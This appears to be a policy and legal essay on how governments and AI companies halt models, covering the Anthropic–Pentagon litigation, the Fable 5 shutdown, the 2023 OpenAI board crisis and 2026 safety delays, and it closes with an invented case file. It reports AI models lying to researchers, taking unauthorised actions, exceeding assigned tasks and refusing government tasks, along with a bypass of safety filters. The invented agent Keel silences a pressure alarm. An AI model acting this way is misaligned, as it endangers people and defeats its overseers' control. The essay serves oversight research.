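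The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

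| Date (2026) | What officials did |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth posted an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk |
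| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal designation |
| 4 March | Anthropic received the letter; Michael emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" on a contract |

Anthropic challenged the two posts and the formal designation. On 27 August Lin ruled, without a trial, that all three were unlawful, and wrote that "the record is slim."

### Why the record failed

Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale, but he wrote it after both posts. Hegseth's post had ended, "This decision is final." Lin inferred that the department had produced the papers to justify a conclusion it had already announced. The government replied that officials are allowed to have a preference beforehand, citing a 2022 Supreme Court case about immigration policy. The agency in that case, Lin noted, had spent six weeks reconsidering, while Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's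 post.

The memo's main factual claim was also wrong. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had asked.

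The department then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Under *Chenery*, a better argument made in court cannot replace the original one. Here the changes also counted as evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

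Section 3252, the statute the department used, required Hegseth to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". It also required him to tell Congress which measures he had considered and why they would not work. He signed a determination with that wording and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none of these documents discussed any alternatives. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

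The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. He explained that his office had taken over this work in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation. According to Lin, the government conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless. She answered that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

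Officials' conduct did not fit the danger they described. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, he would have been treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael sent his friendly email two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Michael's email was not part of the administrative record, but Lin admitted it under an exception for evidence of bad faith, so an agency cannot count on keeping an awkward message from a judge by leaving it out of the record.

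Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The posts made this easier to prove because Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke". An official who announces a halt in similar terms gives the developer evidence that the safety reasons are a pretext.

### Notice, and what counts as urgent

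Anthropic knew the department disliked its contract terms but learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The letter of 4 March took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to ask for reconsideration. The government argued that this and the right to sue were enough.

To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that it had lost more than its reputation. It had also lost the right to compete for federal work, and it expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin relied on a ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had required the government to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it planned to rely on, and let the company respond at least in writing. The government can act before taking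 these steps only if it shows a particular need for urgency.

Courts let officials act without warning in some emergencies, such as when they freeze a suspected terrorist group's money, which would probably disappear if the group were warned. The Pentagon faced no comparable emergency. It controlled its own copies of Claude, decided when to install a new one, and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It also couldn't cite secrecy as a reason, because it later filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

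This part of the ruling is about accuracy as well as fairness. A model's developers usually know things about it that a government does not, including whether they can switch it off remotely. A short conversation with them might have shown the Pentagon that its main fear was unfounded.

### What happens to a defective order?

Lin set aside the designation and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing the measures, while leaving the department free to end its contracts lawfully. The government had asked her to send the designation back to officials to fix and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit had done this in Hesai's case and two earlier cases about groups listed as terrorists, because it found only procedural errors. Lin refused because the designation also failed on its substance, and because the government had shown no harm during the five months an earlier injunction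 suspended it.

When an agency makes a mistake, judges consider how serious it was and how much disruption would follow if they cancelled the decision. Weighing both could help a safety regulator. If an agency forgot to send a developer the evidence but the model really was helping people attack hospitals, a judge might well keep the model off while the agency held a proper hearing.

Temporary measures are also harder to challenge under the APA, which mostly covers final decisions. On one of its APA claims, Anthropic lost against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the papers did not show that the agencies had made a final decision to drop Claude. An interim suspension with a short time limit might avoid APA review for the same reason. The Constitution would still apply, though. Lin found that the same five agencies had violated Anthropic's right to notice.

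### The court that sided with the government

The government's case rested on trust. AI models are opaque, so a customer cannot fully check what a supplier has put into one. The department said it had lost confidence in Anthropic after the company insisted on its restrictions, criticised the department in the press and, through an unnamed executive, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department's lawyers argued that predicting such risks is its job and that judges should defer to it.

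Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar criticism for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agrees with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that he had no statutory basis for that order.

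The scope of the orders also caused trouble. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, lists what the Justice Department told the court the measures did not cover, such as contractors' use of Claude for work unrelated to the department. Hegseth's post contained no such exception, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company in fear or confusion. A public authority should decide what its order covers before announcing it.

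The department had also excluded Claude under a separate 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during a war.

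On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority relied on restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad, and found that Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

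Differences between the two laws explain part of the conflict. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a product. The 2018 law also lets an agency act before giving notice in urgent national security cases. Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were the government's weakest documents.

But the courts interpreted similar facts differently. Some of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin saw a technical problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. The D.C. Circuit majority treated refusals of government tasks as evidence that Claude might be unreliable in an operation. Its ruling suggests that, in wartime, a thin record may be enough if judges accept that the danger is real and that the decision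 belongs to the executive.

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, accusing Hegseth of skipping the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government's appeal against Lin's first, temporary injunction was on hold in August, awaiting the D.C. Circuit's decision. ABC News reported in September that her August ruling remained in effect.

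Meanwhile, the department had reconsidered and reaffirmed its exclusion of Anthropic in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Reconsideration gives an agency a second chance to examine the company's answers and record its reasons. Anthropic complained that the department was slow to tell it about the June decision too.

### How a safety regulator could do better

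A safety regulator would often have a stronger case for urgency than the Pentagon had, because the public can misuse a model at any moment. It would also have less reason to argue about trust, since it could point to something the model had done.

Suppose an agency learns at noon on a Friday that a trick lets anyone use a popular model to write working ransomware. Its engineers reproduce the result by one o'clock. The agency then sends the developer the test and asks whether it can reproduce the result and whether it can block this use without shutting down the rest of the model. The developer answers at three that a filter would take four days to build. At four the agency orders a suspension until Wednesday, explains in one page why it cannot wait for the filter, and offers a hearing on Monday.

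The developer would have had only a few hours to respond, but the agency would know that its facts were right and that no narrower measure was ready. It could show both with messages sent that afternoon. Courts might still disagree about whether the suspension was necessary, but they would have much less reason to suspect that officials invented the explanation later.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

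In June 2026 the US government ordered a halt about as quickly as this, but gave the public much less explanation. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, with safety filters, to the public on 9 June. It limited the underlying model, Mythos 5, to about 150 vetted organisations that do defensive security work.

eWeek reconstructs what happened next, partly from other outlets' reports. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest investors, bypassed Fable 5's filters and reached the hacking abilities of the model underneath. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary. The White House asked the National Security Agency to check the finding, and the agency concluded that users could indeed strip away the safeguards.

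At about 1 p.m. on 12 June the White House called Anthropic and demanded that it disable both models within roughly an hour and a half. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred access by "any foreign national", including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its older models stayed online.

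The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the problem and refused to fix it. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly". Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said that Fable 5 had only found existing flaws in code it was given to analyse, a task that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models on sale could do without any bypass.

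A published record could settle much of this disagreement. If the National Security Agency ran the same test on GPT-5.5, the result would show whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. A note of the 1 p.m. call could show whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or only asked for more time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities".

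The government's secrecy also encouraged people to suspect its motives. Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that has recently fought with a developer has a greater need to show that it would treat a competitor's model the same way.

The order did not match the reported danger very closely. An American criminal could exploit the bypass as easily as a foreign one, while a foreign hospital using Fable 5 for paperwork posed no such risk. Officials may have chosen an export control because it was the quickest tool they had. Just Security similarly argues that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off directives.

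Both models stayed offline for at least six days. On 15 June, Anthropic executives met government researchers at the Commerce Department, with Lutnick joining by phone. eWeek reported on 18 June that the department was willing in principle to let Fable 5 return, but would keep the controls until Anthropic had fixed the bypass to the administration's satisfaction. That standard doesn't tell a developer what fix would be enough. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end it, and whether other models had the same weakness. If officials had named the required test in the order, Anthropic's engineers could have started work on it that evening.

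### Can a court review an export control?

The most likely legal basis for the June order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because the order covered every foreign national in the world.

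Congress largely exempted decisions under this Act from the APA, including its judicial review provisions, so a developer generally cannot challenge an export control as arbitrary and capricious. It can argue that officials went far beyond their legal powers, but this is difficult. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that had challenged its place on a trade blacklist, because the company had not shown that the department clearly exceeded its authority.

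Anthropic could have argued that those powers did not apply because nothing was being exported. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but not the model itself, and the Commerce Department has advised in the past that providing computing power as a service is not normally an export. The department could reply that it can also restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes, even when nothing crosses a border. It would then need evidence linking the bypass to such weapons, and evidence of a general ability to find software flaws might not be enough.

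Constitutional claims also survive the exemption. If Anthropic had sued over the lack of notice, the government would have had a stronger defense than the Pentagon did, because strangers could have used the bypass that afternoon. It would have had more trouble explaining why it could not give reasons and hold a hearing soon afterwards. Officials can withhold classified test results, but the *Hesai* ruling suggests they should normally hand over the unclassified part.

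This leaves an odd gap in US law. The Pentagon needed written findings and a report to Congress before it could exclude Anthropic from its sensitive systems as a supply chain risk, but the Commerce Department could take the company's main product away from the public with a private letter. A court would have had little power under the APA to examine the department's reasons.

### How the EU would restrict a model

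The EU's AI Act requires more explanation from a public authority. It has separate procedures for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models like Fable 5. Both have applied since 2 August 2026, so the European Commission could not have used them in June.

Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority can impose provisional measures itself. It must then send the Commission and the other member states the details of the system, the breach and the risk, along with the company's arguments. They normally have three months to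 object, and if none of them does, the measure counts as justified. If there is a dispute, it goes to the Commission.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article requires "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk before the Commission demands new safeguards, but does not repeat those words for a recall. The omission seems odd, since a recall is the harsher measure. In practice the Commission would still have to show that the recall was proportionate, and EU judges would ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

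A 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement gives companies the same basic rights under both articles. An authority must state the "exact grounds" for its measure, send them to the company without delay and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

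| | US section 3252 | US export-control letter | EU Article 79 | EU Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of War | Commerce Department | National authority | European Commission |
| Reasons | Written determination and notice to Congress | No duty to publish them | Exact grounds, sent to the company | Exact grounds, sent to the provider |
| Hearing first | Only if the Constitution requires it | Only if the Constitution requires it | Ten working days, unless urgent | Ten working days, unless urgent |
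| Narrower options | Must find that none is reasonably available | No express duty | Must be proportionate | Must be necessary and proportionate |
| Who reviews it | Federal courts, under the APA and the Constitution | Federal courts, on narrower grounds | National courts | EU courts |

Under these rules, the Commission could still have acted against Fable 5 on the day it learned of the bypass, if it could justify the urgency. But it would have had to tell Anthropic exactly what was wrong, then hear the company and reconsider. EU courts also generally expect the reasons to be in the decision itself, much as US courts do under *Chenery*.

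The comparison with the Pentagon case is weaker. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not have taken the same shape in Europe. But the AI Act would have offered Anthropic little help in a purely military dispute, because it does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security.

The European procedure may also be slower in practice. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model running on servers in California. If a provider ignores a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must first send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. A provider that thinks the Commission is wrong could leave the model on during that time. By contrast, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours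 of receiving a US letter that gave the public no reasons.

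## What helps a halt survive political pressure?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within five days staff and investors had pushed them into taking him back. This is the best-documented case of an AI company's oversight body making a lawful decision and having it reversed almost at once, although the decision was not a safety halt.

### What the board knew and what it said

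Four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to remove Altman on 17 November. Their public statement mentioned a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

The directors had plenty of examples. Sutskever, also OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at other directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and many of the screenshots he included came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes,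 and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Outsiders would have easily understood Murati's account of being wrongly told that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), the board already knew about the incident in 2023. But Hagey reports that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied evidence. They had made her interim chief executive and were counting on her to calm the staff.

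Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said the board told almost nobody except its lawyers before firing Sam Altman, because it expected him to undermine it if he found out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the firing minutes before the public did.

Other people then explained the directors' decision for them. The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Their letter, which Murati and Sutskever both signed, complained to the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence". Bloomberg reported that even Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired to replace Murati, would leave unless the directors gave him their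 reasons in writing.

After Altman returned, a new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, says the firm read more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. It also criticises the directors for rushing the decision without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

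OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so the summary is weak evidence on whether he deserved to be fired. Its criticisms of the procedure are more credible, because Toner's own account confirms the secrecy.

### Would a better record have saved the decision?

Perhaps no record could have made the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman last. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and was ready to hire everyone who could use it. If nearly all the staff had left, the directors would have had almost no one to do the company's work, however good their evidence was.

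This explains most of what happened, but money alone doesn't easily explain why Sutskever changed sides after writing the case against Altman.

Murati had also supplied much of the evidence before she signed the letter. The letter's complaint about missing evidence may have been partly a convenient argument for people with shares to sell, but Shear had none and reportedly made the same complaint.

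Publishing one or two examples might have kept some senior staff from signing the employee letter and given the directors time for a proper inquiry. It probably would not have kept Altman out permanently while Microsoft's offer stood. An agreement with Murati before the vote about what she would say publicly might have helped more than another fifty pages of evidence.

According to the staff letter, the directors also told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That argument is legally defensible for a nonprofit with no stockholders, but it was weaker politically because employees took it as indifference to their work.

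A halt usually threatens staff less than this dismissal did, because people seldom lose their jobs or a chance to sell shares over a three-week delay. But a long halt just before a stock market listing might cause a similar revolt.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

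It is still unclear who made the decision. The company's head of safety systems explained the behaviour in specific terms but left "the bar" vague, so it could be a number in a test plan or a judgement someone made that week.

The decision held, but it was easy to keep. No customer lost a product, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The decision did not satisfy everyone who wanted OpenAI to do more, since Florida's attorney general was still seeking an injunction.

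### Anthropic holds back twice

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays on 30 November, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats a pause in releases and a delay in training as one decision, but the passages Johnson quotes show that they were separate.

Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its staff's use of one model while it ran further tests and strengthened its monitoring.

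Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model by six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on sale were unaffected. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

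| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explained it | Head of safety systems | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Stated reason | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Classifiers below the required standard | Security and alignment need more work |
| What ends it | Nothing; OpenAI cancelled the launch | Better classifiers | Satisfactory progress, judged in January |
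| Earliest end date | None | None announced | January 2027 |

Amodei wrote about what "we" had decided, and the news reports do not mention a vote by Anthropic's board or a role for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he also said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay.

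Sceptics may question Amodei's statement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the previous weekend. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to the findings. This does not contradict Amodei, since a research finding is not a security incident. But if anyone later alleges that the findings caused the delay, a dated internal memo giving the original reasons would be the best answer.

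Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay appeared. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, but a stockholder would struggle to claim that announcing the delay had cost them money.

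The listing could matter more in the long run, because stockholders can now sue over how directors balance profit against safety with only $2 million of shares instead of 2% of the company.

As of early December, the training delay was still in force and the January review had yet to happen.

### Marketing, or a real cost?

Anthropic's critics had been ready for an announcement like this since September, when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls existential risk the company's marketing department. He complains that Amodei proposed to slow "the frontier" without pausing any training, and that the phrase "functions like a moat" against competitors.

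Amodei had anticipated this charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". The delay is better evidence of this than his word, which proves little. It postponed training, and Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

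The charge that a halt is marketing is also partly true by Amodei's own account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A halt can therefore be both sincere and good for the brand. The benefit to the brand would help in a Delaware court because it gives directors a business reason for the halt, but it makes the motive look worse in public. People are unlikely to believe a company that denies the benefit altogether.

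### Who benefits from the rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve the current ranking of companies or cost smaller firms more than they can afford.

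Amodei's November proposals fit that suspicion only in part. A rich company could more easily pay for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. But he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with a federal law to shield AI companies from liability for harm they cause. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both, though he calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

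An oversight body can reduce this suspicion by keeping the halt separate from any campaign for legislation. Amodei announced his company's delays in the same essay as his legislative proposals, which made it easy to read the delays as advertising for them. A separate notice giving the reason and end date would have been harder to attack.

### Losing ground to rivals

Anthropic itself has raised the objection that a careful company merely hands the lead to a careless one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this was the company's main argument for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

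In August Anthropic still took roughly that line. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's training pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safeguards were good enough to carry on. But Anthropic already had no plan to release a stronger internal model known as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By 1 September Anthropic had disclosed pauses in some training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions.

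A critic could call this inconsistent, but Anthropic could answer that six weeks is very different from the open-ended pause it rejected in February, and that the evidence had changed. Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A six-week delay does more competitive harm when a company's lead is small. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), published the day before Amodei's essay, argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead when it most needs to pause. If that is right, a six-week delay could use up the whole lead unless competitors slow down too. Johnson reads the announcement as an attempt to persuade them to slow down. Anthropic should record its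 own reasons for the delay, since a pause that depends on competitors' plans can raise antitrust questions.

### Is the standard arbitrary?

OpenAI spoke of a bar and Anthropic of a standard, but neither company gave outsiders a number they could check. A customer who thinks a halt was excessive and a campaigner who thinks it came too late can therefore both call the decision arbitrary.

A halt is harder to defend when it seems inconsistent with an earlier release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity, but withheld the successor less than four weeks later. A reasonable explanation is that safeguards can contain a dangerous skill more easily than a tendency to disobey. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models unless it shows how often each misbehaved on the same tests.

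Anthropic has a similar gap between its proposals and its practice. Amodei suggests that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The company can fairly say that it is running an experiment and that competitors face no such limit, but it should still expect people to ask why its own wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei suggests.

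### What seems to help

These cases are weak evidence. Even if the three halts in the table were independent and had all survived, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. They are not independent, since two come from the same company and the same essay. Anthropic's halts have also lasted only weeks so far, and companies may have dropped other halts that the public never heard about.

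The 2026 halts also faced little pressure. Management supported them, so nobody had to overrule a chief executive. Johnson describes a midterm election campaign shaped partly by voters' anger at AI companies, which made it a favorable time to announce a delay. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee twice requested a delay and met no pushback. Those requests, which were private, are the closest there has been to a test of an independent body. No AI safety committee is yet known to have publicly halted a popular product against management's wishes.

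With that caution, the clearest difference between 2023 and 2026 is who had agreed beforehand. An oversight body that expects resistance should find out whether the engineers will carry out the halt and whether the executive who must explain it will defend it in public. Toner's fear of a leak was reasonable, so the body may have to consult only three or four people. If one of them will support the halt only in private, as Murati apparently did, the body should know that before it votes.

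It also needs a reason it can publish. If the best evidence comes from a confidential complaint, someone should look for test results or documents that support the same conclusion without exposing the source. The public version can be short:

> We are delaying this model because it opened accounts it had no permission to use in 6 of 200 tests. The current model did so once in 200. We will run the tests again on 10 May and publish the result.

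Customers also learn from this hypothetical notice what would end the halt. Anthropic set a review date for its training delay but didn't publish a test, while its release pause depends on a requirement and has no date. A halt with neither a date nor a condition encourages people to lobby for its end, because nobody can tell whether it should end. Conditions can also be met in stages. When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August, it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

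Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. A product manager who wanted the engineers back could then ask which criteria remained unmet, and had less to gain from complaining to the chief executive.

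The notice includes a comparison with the current model for consistency. Anthropic objected to the June government order partly because competitors' models could do the same thing as Fable 5, and a company's customers can raise the same objection about its other products. If the older model misbehaves just as often, the body should restrict both models or explain why it treats them differently before it announces anything.

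## What would a defensible file contain?

A company that can explain a halt to its customers in three sentences still needs a few records to support that explanation. In this invented case, a Delaware company called Ferrol sells an AI agent named Keel that helps run 900 factories and water utilities. Keel reads sensors, plans maintenance and advises the staff. Through a feature called direct control, it can also change machine settings itself.

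At 02:10 on 1 June, an operator at a chemical plant reports that Keel has silenced a pressure alarm that kept interrupting the agent's work. Nobody is hurt. By the time Ferrol restores Keel, the file is about 14 pages long, not counting test logs.

| Document | Date | Pages | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident note | 1 June | ½ | When the warning arrived and what the officer did about it |
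| Evaluation summary | 2 June | 2 | What the engineers had found, and what they had not tested |
| Authority and interests sheet | 2 June | ½ | That the committee had the power to act, and who had a stake |
| Options paper | 2 June | 2 | That the directors compared the halt with a narrower step |
| Advice | 2 June | 3 | Whom the directors relied on, and for what |
| Minutes | 3 June | 2 | What each director knew and how each voted |
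| Resolution | 3 June | 1 | What the committee ordered, and until when |
| Notices and switch-off log | 3 June | 1 | What customers heard, and that engineers carried out the order |
| Resumption record | 16 June | 2 | Why the committee ended the halt |

A document belongs in this file if someone needed it to order, carry out or end the halt. Ferrol also keeps its chat messages and drafts, but separately from the directors' papers.

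Companies have little standard guidance to follow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists playbooks for AI incidents as work still to be done and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness.

### The first two days

Ruth Adeyemi, Ferrol's head of safety, suspends all of Keel at 02:50 for 60 hours and writes a six-line note. In the line she will need later, she explains that she suspended the whole system rather than just direct control because she cannot yet tell whether Keel has another way to reach the machines. The plants switch to manual control, as their contracts with Ferrol provide. *Deployment Corrections* recommends agreeing on such fallbacks in advance with customers whose safety depends on a model.

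The next day Tomas Varga, who runs the company's tests, sends the directors a summary. Its main paragraphs might read:

> Keel silenced an alarm in 12 of 400 simulated runs with direct control on. In 5 of 400 runs with direct control off, it advised an operator to silence one. We do not know the cause. We used the same safeguards that customers have, and did not test tasks longer than eight hours. If all of Keel comes back tomorrow, we think there is a 10% chance of a serious accident in the next 14 days, though it could be as low as 4% or as high as 20%. Three of us estimated this separately, using our judgement, and then compared answers.

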